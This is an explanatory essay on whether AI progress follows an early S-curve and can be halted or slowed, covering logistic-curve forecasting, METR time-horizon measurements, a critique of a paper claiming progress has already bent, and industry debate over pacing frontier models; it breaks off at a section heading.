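# Is AI on the early part of an S-curve, and can its progress be halted?

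## The claim, its premises and the three curves it mixes

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off towards a limit. Forecasters draw such curves for epidemics, the spread of new products and the performance of technologies such as aircraft. A common argument in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy is that AI is a new industrial revolution and is still on the early, steep part of its S-curve, so nobody can stop it.

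The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build them by training very large neural networks, at first mostly on text. For much of the period since 2019, developers improved their models largely by using more data and more compute, the computation used to train or run a model.

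In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow this process down, which made whether anyone could do so a practical question. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct.

### The argument, premise by premise

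Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. AI progress follows an S-curve and is still on its early, steep part.
2. AI is a technology of the industrial revolution's kind.
3. Nobody can stop technologies of that kind once they are under way.

The conclusion has two parts: a halt to AI development is unrealistic, and attempts to slow it down are futile.

Different people accept different parts of this claim. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, accepts something close to the first two premises. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), he writes that AI is perhaps comparable to the Industrial Revolution but on a much faster timescale, and he expects further breakthroughs because it is "such a young technology". But he does not conclude that nobody can change AI's course. He warns of job losses and loss of control "unless we act quickly", and calls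 for urgent research on how to live with machines smarter than people. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cautiously places AI among the general-purpose technologies, which, like steam and electricity, have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy.

Amodei made the clearest statement of the claim that nobody can stop AI eight months before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described as a warning about AI's imminent risks. Amodei's essay called "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable. His reasons were that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, needing little more than the right data and enough computation, and that authoritarian countries would carry on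 if companies in democratic countries stopped. Neither reason depends on an S-curve or on a likeness to the steam engine.

The argument also doesn't show that slowing AI is futile, since people can often slow a process that they cannot end. If AI is like the technologies of the industrial revolution, and nobody can stop technologies of that kind, it follows only that nobody can stop AI, wherever it is on its curve.

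### The logistic curve

The standard mathematical form of an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is time, and f(t) is the level of the growing quantity at that time. L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The date t0 is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down; on a logistic curve this happens at exactly half the ceiling. The number k sets the pace, so a larger k fits the same S into fewer years. The constant e is about 2.718.

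The slope of the curve at any moment is k × f × (1 − f/L), so growth depends on the current level (f) and the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached (1 − f/L). Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with the total number of cases in an epidemic. Early on, few people are infected and nearly everyone they meet can still catch the disease, so the total grows almost exponentially, doubling every 0.69/k units of time. Midway through, there are many carriers and still many people left to infect, so the daily number of new cases peaks. Late in the epidemic, few people are left to infect, and the total slowly approaches its ceiling.

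The phrase "early, steep part" is ambiguous, as an example shows. Suppose a curve has a ceiling of 100, a k of 1 per year and an inflection point in year 5. The quantity is 0.7 at the start, 1.8 after one year, 27 in year 4, 50 in year 5 and 99 in year 10. It multiplies by 2.7 in the first year but gains just over one point. Between years 4 and 5 it gains 23 points, although it less than doubles. The early part is therefore steep only in percentage terms. Measured in points, the curve is steepest at the inflection point, when half of the growth is over and the slowing is about to begin. Someone who places AI on the early, steep part needs to say which kind of steepness they mean, because steepness in percentage terms implies that most of the growth lies ahead, while steepness in points implies that half of it is done.

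### One curve, two opposite forecasts

People use the S-curve to predict both a long climb and a plateau. The columnist Gautam Mukunda takes the optimistic side in Bloomberg's *AI Is Hitting the Sweet Part of the S-Curve* (2026). He starts with the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Mukunda sees the same pattern in AI. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of 50 per year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. These figures are good evidence that demand is growing fast, but much weaker evidence about how far away the ceiling is, since growth would be fast both early on the curve and near its middle.

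Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), takes the other side. "Scaling is saturating," he said while chief AI scientist at Meta, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. In his view, training language models on ever more data had begun to bring diminishing returns. This forecast covers only that method. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in all domains. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal representation that would let a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly.

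*All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a more general version of the plateau view. It criticizes charts of AI progress for rarely showing where growth will end, although all growth ends, and says people should have seen that scale alone would stop producing gains. Alexander grants that the slogan in the title is "technically true" but objects to how people use it. He replies that the curve has to bend at some point, but "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

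The two camps can agree on the formula and still disagree about the ceiling, L, and the inflection point, t0. Because the shape of the curve does not settle either value, both camps need other reasons for their views. A person who expects a plateau soon needs a reason to think that the ceiling is low or the inflection point near, such as a shortage of data or a flaw in the method, and a person who expects a long climb needs a reason to think the opposite. This disagreement matters for the argument about stopping AI because people have much less reason to consider a halt if the technology is about to level off by itself.

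### Capability, inputs and adoption

Part of the disagreement arises because people plot different things and call all of them "AI progress". At least three curves are in play.

The capability curve tracks what the best AI systems can do. Amodei refers to this curve in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he writes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The input curve tracks the compute, money, data and research effort that people put into AI. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a European report with figures up to early 2025, put the AI spending of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at nearly $170 billion in the first three quarters of 2024, 56% more than a year earlier. The adoption curve tracks how many people or firms use AI, and how much. *Beyond the AI Hype* reported that ChatGPT had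 400 million weekly users.

The three curves differ in how much anyone can know about their ceilings. The number of people and firms limits how many can adopt AI, but not how heavily they use it. Spending is limited to what investors and economies can afford. Nobody can confidently predict a ceiling for capability, and even the units used to measure it are a matter of choice.

It is quite possible to be right about one curve and wrong about another:

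- **Capability and adoption.** Someone who predicted in 2024 that models would improve quickly was right. If the same person assumed that companies would put those models to profitable use just as quickly, the evidence is much less kind. In Goldman Sachs' *The outlook for AI adoption as advancements in the technology accelerate*, technical achievements are "racing ahead" while adoption by companies still has to prove itself and overcome corporate inertia.
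- **Adoption and capability.** LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning could improve speech recognition, basically every mobile speech recognition system used a neural network. Adoption in that niche was nearly complete. An observer who concluded that deep learning had run its course would have missed the advances in image recognition that followed, and the language models after them.
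- **Capability and inputs.** The falling prices in Mukunda's column mean that a given level of capability needs less and less money. A person who noticed this, and inferred that AI companies would soon need less computing power, would have been right about the cost of capability and wrong about inputs. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in a single year.

LeCun's remark about scaling connects the input and capability curves, since it concerns how much capability an extra unit of input adds. Even if he is right that more training data helps less than it used to, capability could keep rising because developers find gains elsewhere. *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* argues that this is roughly what happened.

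The argument that AI is unstoppable relies on different curves at different points, without acknowledgment. Its S-curve premise is most naturally read as a claim about capability, although Mukunda supports his version with prices, revenue and computing capacity. The comparison with the industrial revolution is largely about adoption. According to the IMF article, such technologies take time to have their full effects because economies have to reorganize around them. The conclusion is about capability again, because people propose to halt the building of more capable models.

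### Halt, pause and slowdown

Proposals to restrain AI vary widely. A halt would indefinitely stop the building of more capable frontier models. A pause would stop some or all frontier development for a limited time. A slowdown, which Amodei calls pacing, would deliberately slow the growth of frontier capability. Under any of them, people could keep using existing models and adopt them more widely.

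The best-known proposal for a pause is a 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it, but in September 2026 he proposed a slowdown. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

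Critics who want more than this have used the same distinctions. The mathematician Olle Häggström likened Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In a follow-up essay at the end of November, Amodei quantified his plan for the first time, saying that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Häggström (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50 in his analogy.

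The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes combining the measures. It argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, and that governments should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, it thinks developers should resume work as slowly as they can without losing to China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

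The argument's conclusion treats halting AI progress and slowing it as the same thing. Amodei's record shows that a person can believe progress can't be halted and still think that slowing it is both possible and necessary. In January he rejected both stopping and substantial slowing. By September he was asking for a slowdown, but in the November essay, which Lifland quotes, he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

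### Three senses of "cannot"

The word "cannot" in the third premise is just as ambiguous. It may mean that stopping AI is physically impossible, that it is politically unlikely, or that no single actor could do it alone.

Physical impossibility is the only one of these that would make every effort futile whatever people decided, and it is the hardest to defend. Amodei came closest to claiming it in January, when he wrote that powerful AI can almost be said to "emerge spontaneously" from data and raw computation. But people have to buy the chips, supply the electricity and start the training run, and they can decline. In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks, The Indian Express reported. Amodei evidently thinks Anthropic could stop too, since he wrote in November that "we would stop" if the company ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

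To call a slowdown politically unlikely is to forecast what governments and companies will choose. In September 2026 there was plenty of support for a gloomy forecast. Alberto reports in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto concluded that a slowdown was not going to happen. He may well be right, but first reactions to a new proposal are weak evidence of what the same governments would accept after a serious accident or under different leaders. The chance of a slowdown also depends partly on how hard people push for one, so a forecast that it won't happen is an odd reason to tell them not to try.

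The remaining sense is about acting alone. One company can stop its own training but not its rivals', and in January Amodei extended the point to all democratic countries together. This is the race argument, and its strength depends on whether rivals could reach and enforce an agreement. Lifland agrees with much of it. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to do this alone. He concludes that international coordination is likely necessary, whereas Amodei had concluded in January that slowing down was untenable.

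## Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

The argument's first premise is that AI is on the early part of its S-curve. To check this from data alone, a forecaster would have to estimate the ceiling from growth so far. But early growth gives almost no information about the ceiling, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is nearly identical to an exponential, which has no ceiling.

### Three curves with the same beginning

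Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. It may be growing exponentially, or along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 or 10,000.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.98 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 39.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91.2 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 99.4 |

After 4 periods the exponential and the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 differ by 0.15%, and after 6 periods by 0.6%. Few measurements of an economy or a technology are precise enough to detect such small differences. With a 10% error, a true value of 16 could be measured as anything from 14.4 to 17.6, so nobody could tell these two curves apart. Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to a million would change the value after 4 periods by only 0.15%.

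After 4 periods, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is already 13% below the exponential, but a forecaster would see that gap only if they knew that the initial growth rate was exactly one doubling per period. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same few points, and an exponential that multiplies by 1.93 each period, instead of by 2, stays within about 4% of the ceiling-100 curve for the first 4 periods. By period 6 the two have clearly separated, with the exponential at 52 and the ceiling-100 curve at 39, but the quantity is then well over a third of the way to its ceiling and less than one period from its inflection point.

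This is because the ceiling, L, appears only in the last factor of the slope formula, 1 − f/L. When the current level, f, is 16, that factor is 0.998 for a ceiling of 10,000 and 0.99998 for a ceiling of a million. Early data therefore give a good estimate of the growth rate, k, but a very poor estimate of the ceiling.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that different parameter values produce practically the same data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is mild if growth is exactly logistic, since three perfect measurements would determine the whole curve and measurement error is the only obstacle. The problem can be more severe because growth need not be logistic. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling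 and only then begin to slow, so no number of perfect measurements below that point would reveal the ceiling.

New products can behave much the same way. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and most people buy later, if at all. If the two groups behave differently, early sales don't show where sales will level off.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) illustrates the mild form with a small simulation. Cook generated 16 random points on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When all the points lay before the inflection point, the software failed to find an answer. When they extended to where the curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The noise was harsh, larger than the signal at the earliest points. But more data would not have fixed the early fits. A reader who repeated the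 exercise with 10,000 early points found that they determined the growth rate well but the ceiling poorly.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, studied the question much more systematically, with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95% confidence and 40,000 fits.) This is encouraging for forecasters who have already reached the inflection point, but it doesn't help them determine whether they have, because they would need to know the ceiling to know that their data cover half the curve.

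Early fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who says he has fitted two or three S-curves a day for 22 years, warns that every fitting program has this bias. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in a simulated epidemic. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of each forecast. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow abruptly.

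*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) fitted a model of COVID-19 under lockdown to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% range for future cases included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The fit gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak because of the lockdown. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, just after the data ended, so the peak doesn't prove the 26% estimate wrong. Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, the likely dates for cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

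Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues' preprint, *Predictability* (2020), describes a test on artificial data with no errors or gaps, in which the possible futures still varied widely. A visible slowdown was not a reliable sign that exponential growth had ended, either. In their model, any lockdown bends the curve, but if the lockdown is too weak, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially at a slower rate.

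Forecasts improve quickly after the turning point. During the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, new cases peaked around 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* estimated the final number of cases at 223 using data up to 25 May, 271 using data up to 29 May, and about 249 from early June. The turning point could be detected only a week after it occurred.

People would therefore see steady exponential growth in AI whether the ceiling were a few doublings away or twenty.

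### Bends forecast too early and too late

Solar power is a well-known case in which forecasters repeatedly expected the curve to bend too soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes scenarios for solar growth every year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these scenarios with actual installations. In edition after edition, the main scenario held annual installations roughly constant, and when they grew instead, the agency projected another flat line from the higher level. The 2018 edition had annual demand declining steadily from around 100 gigawatts (GW) until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the agency expected additions of nearly 600 GW in that year alone, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast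 for solar growth* (2025).

The IEA has a partial defence, because its main scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, and they went further. It raised its forecast for renewable power by 76% between 2020 and 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, and attributed the largest revision to the energy crisis and the new policies that followed. Koomey objects that policy was never the only cause of growth. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of total production, so even constant sales would make panels much cheaper, and cheaper panels should sell better. Commercial forecasters, who had no need to hold policy constant, made similar mistakes. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected installations to top out at 120–125 GW a year through 2024, PV Tech reports, but the industry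 installed about 135 GW in 2020.

The agency is now forecasting a plateau again. Its 2025 scenarios have solar additions averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Its record is a reason to doubt this forecast, but it could be right this time, since annual additions have to level off eventually. The agency also expects a slight dip in 2026–2028, which it attributes to slowdowns in China and the United States.

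Birth rates show the same pattern in reverse, since their decline has to flatten out somewhere above zero. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander faults the United Nations (UN) for repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilize. The errors came more from an assumption than from a bad curve fit. The UN's 2008 projections, for instance, assumed that fertility in almost every country would converge on 1.85 children per woman. The UN still expects South Korea's fertility to recover from 0.7 children per woman to 1 by mid-century and 1.3 by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* (2026).

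South Korea's statisticians have erred in both directions when forecasting the birth rate. They repeatedly postponed the year they expected it to reach its lowest point, as Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'* describes. In 2021 they forecast a low of 0.7 in 2024, followed by a rise. Two years later, with the rate still falling, they instead forecast a further decline to 0.65 in 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The latest rate in Our World in Data is 0.75. The 2021 forecast now looks roughly right, and the statisticians seem to have dropped it just before the decline ended.

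Other forecasters have extended a trend too far. Two agencies overestimated population growth between 1960 and 1970, according to the US National Academies, because they failed to predict the fall in births after the baby boom. More recently, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponentials to AI test scores that cannot exceed 100%. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that one of these curves, at 87% in early March, would have passed 100% around 21 April. An exponential was plainly the wrong shape, since the ceiling was known in advance. But the ceiling was only on the test, and a model that scores 100% can still improve.

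We can't tell from such cases which mistake is more common, because Alexander chose his to make a point, and gave first place to a Wharton team's fit of AI data. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that S-curves fitted to early data tend to bend too soon. Besides the simulations, Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

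### Stacked S-curves

A forecaster who correctly spots a bend in the curve may still be seeing only part of the process. A technology's progress often flattens because engineers have exhausted one method, and a different method then takes over. Each method has its own S-curve, and overall performance can keep climbing after one levels off.

Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which he divides into three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its limits, then replaced it with a better one. Someone who fitted a curve to propeller aircraft alone could have predicted their top speed correctly and still been badly wrong about how fast people would fly. But the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, and according to Alexander nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop something faster.

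Extending the worked example shows how misleading the handover is. Suppose a second technology appears in period 6, alongside the curve with a ceiling of 100. It also starts at 1 and initially doubles each period, but its ceiling is 10,000. The combined total rises from 76 in period 8 to 107 in period 10, an increase of only 41%, whereas at first it quadrupled in two periods. A forecaster in period 10 would see a plateau, because the new technology still makes up only 15% of the total. But the total then reaches 349 in period 14 and 1,029 in period 16, almost tripling in two periods.

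Modis thinks such handovers follow a regular pattern, and calculates that a new process should ideally reach 3% of its own ceiling when the old one has reached about 90% of its ceiling. The calculation applies to smooth successions and doesn't guarantee that a successor will appear. Because S-curves can stack, the flattening of one method is weaker evidence that progress is ending, but anyone who expects progress to continue still has to say where the next method will come from.

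### Lindy's law as a default

If forecasters can't tell from the data or the shape of the curve when a trend will bend, they may want a default. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has continued already. In his example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers learns from signs that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and another 10 minutes ago. The second is quite likely to erupt in the next hour, but the first is very unlikely to, because arriving at the very end of a 100,000-year wait would be a remarkable coincidence.

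The usual mathematical version assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last very much longer than the rest. If a trend has already lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

1 − (t / (t + s))^a

where the exponent a determines how rare long lifetimes are. Alexander counts AI's current trend from 2019, which makes it 7 years old. With an exponent of 1, the chance that it ends within 2 years is 1 − 7/9, or 2/9, which is about 22%. It has an even chance of lasting at least another 7 years. (Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but this is the median. With an exponent of 1 the mean is infinite.)

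The 22% depends heavily on the starting date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Other dates are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when the field got its name | 70 years | 3% |
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's alternative | 9 years | 18% |
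| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 33% |

The exponent matters about as much. If a trend is 7 years old, an exponent of 0.5 gives it a 12% chance of ending within 2 years and an even chance of lasting at least 21 more. An exponent of 2 gives it a 40% chance of ending within 2 years and an even chance of lasting at least 2.9 more. The Pareto distribution is also an assumption. If a trend had the same chance of ending every year, its age wouldn't affect how much longer it was likely to last. Many things, such as human lives, become more likely to end as they age. Alexander concedes that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean in the case of AI.

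The geyser argument also depends on the visitor arriving at a random moment, whereas people started asking how long AI progress would last because it had become dramatic. Lindy's law predicts when a trend will change, and that change could be a speed-up, so the 22% isn't the probability of a plateau. The law also doesn't predict the height of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues say that a closely related rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott can be applied to the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known, but only with caution.

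Still, Lindy's law is useful against someone who is certain that the bend is imminent but whose only reason is that all exponentials end. Alexander recommends it only under "true ignorance" and thinks a forecaster who understands what drives the trend should use that knowledge instead.

The 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Brazil shows how such knowledge can help. Case counts alone could not reveal the turning point in advance. But mosquitoes spread Zika and are scarce from May each year, so epidemiologists could infer that the turning point would probably come before May 2016. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size became much more stable once the model included an assumed date for the turning point, and that they were better the closer that date was to the real one.

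Knowing the causes does not always make precise forecasts possible. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that the final size of an outbreak can be highly uncertain even when its average rates of infection and recovery are known perfectly, because chance plays a large part.

Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, so they can estimate how long developers could keep adding computing power at the present rate. They know much less about why more computing power makes models more capable, or how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data. They can therefore predict a slowdown in computing power growth more reliably than a slowdown in capability growth.

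## What curve fits to AI capability data show

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI's capability curve had already passed its bend. They used the best-known data on AI progress, the time horizons published since March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had found exponential growth in the same data, with any bend far in the future. The two results can differ because a curve fit depends on what the numbers measure and on which errors the fitting method penalizes.

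### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, because tasks can always get longer.

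METR's original suite had 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives their lengths as 1 second to 16 hours. To measure these lengths, METR timed people with relevant expertise, who earned extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.

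It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is its time horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and β sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This curve describes one model on tasks of different lengths, so its S shape doesn't show whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

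METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The line fits very well, accounting for 98% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.98).

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if stronger people had attempted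 the harder tasks, but testing this requires data that METR has not released.

### The main values and the 2026 revisions

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. The suite now has 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours has more than doubled (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and some changed considerably. The table gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

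| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. On the original suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. On the revised suite, these fell to 131 and 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. But growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run trend on both suites.

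The suite also can't measure very long horizons precisely, because its longest original tasks take a person about 16 hours. Once a model completes most of those, METR can tell only that its horizon is long. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. In January, METR was already warning that the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks.

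METR responded on 20 November 2026 with another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

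### The case that the bend has already happened

The Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) published their challenge to METR, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, before most of these later results. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons, measured in minutes, for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, and reported an inflection point far in the future.

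A bend in a fitted curve is weak evidence without a reason for it, as the fits to early epidemics showed. Ge and colleagues offer a reason. In their view, AI first improved because developers trained larger models on more data, until the cost became prohibitive. Then developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and this second technology kept overall progress going. They write a model's horizon as a product:

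h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

Here b is the model's base ability, r is the ability that reasoning adds (zero for a model that doesn't reason), and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Multiplying b and r makes sense if reasoning amplifies what the base model can already do, and so adds little to a weak one.

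They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all k technologies are growing exponentially, and their product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. When a technology passes its inflection point, it largely stops contributing to growth, and the growth rate falls by about one. With three technologies, the growth rate goes from 3 to 2 to 1. After the last inflection point, the product stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling. A series of breakthroughs can therefore look like one long exponential until the breakthroughs stop.

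The theorem fits METR's data less well than the researchers suggest. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve, or of a product of logistic curves, can only fall. But METR's doubling time shortened from 165 days for models since 2023 to 109 days for models since 2024, so the percentage growth rate rose. The researchers' two-part model can accommodate this only because it switches reasoning on partway through, which lets growth jump.

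Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either view, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Their forecast of a plateau depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, which they leave others to judge. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract, they still say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI.

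### What the squared errors measure

The logistic curve seems much more accurate than the other curves. Ge and colleagues compare curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the data, with gaps measured in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
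| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 |

Taking square roots, the logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

But squaring errors in minutes makes the score depend almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-4's horizon on the original suite was 5.4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add only 2 to the mean squared error. A curve that was 50% too low for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, would add about 500. The score therefore barely reflects how well a curve fits the first five years of data, when the horizon grew from about two seconds to several minutes.

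METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of time horizons, where an error of 50% counts the same for every model. The logistic curve was free to follow the last few points closely in minutes, the unit the table uses to measure both curves' errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The model with two exponentials, in the bottom row, reduces to METR's single exponential if reasoning contributes nothing, so it could have done at least as well if the researchers had fitted both to the same target. It scores more than eight times worse because they fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks.

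The test is also in-sample, meaning each curve is scored on the data used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable parameters usually does better on such a test, whether or not it forecasts well, and the logistic curve has three while METR's exponential has two. With only 15 models, little data could be held back for testing, but newer models have since provided a test of the curves' forecasts.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

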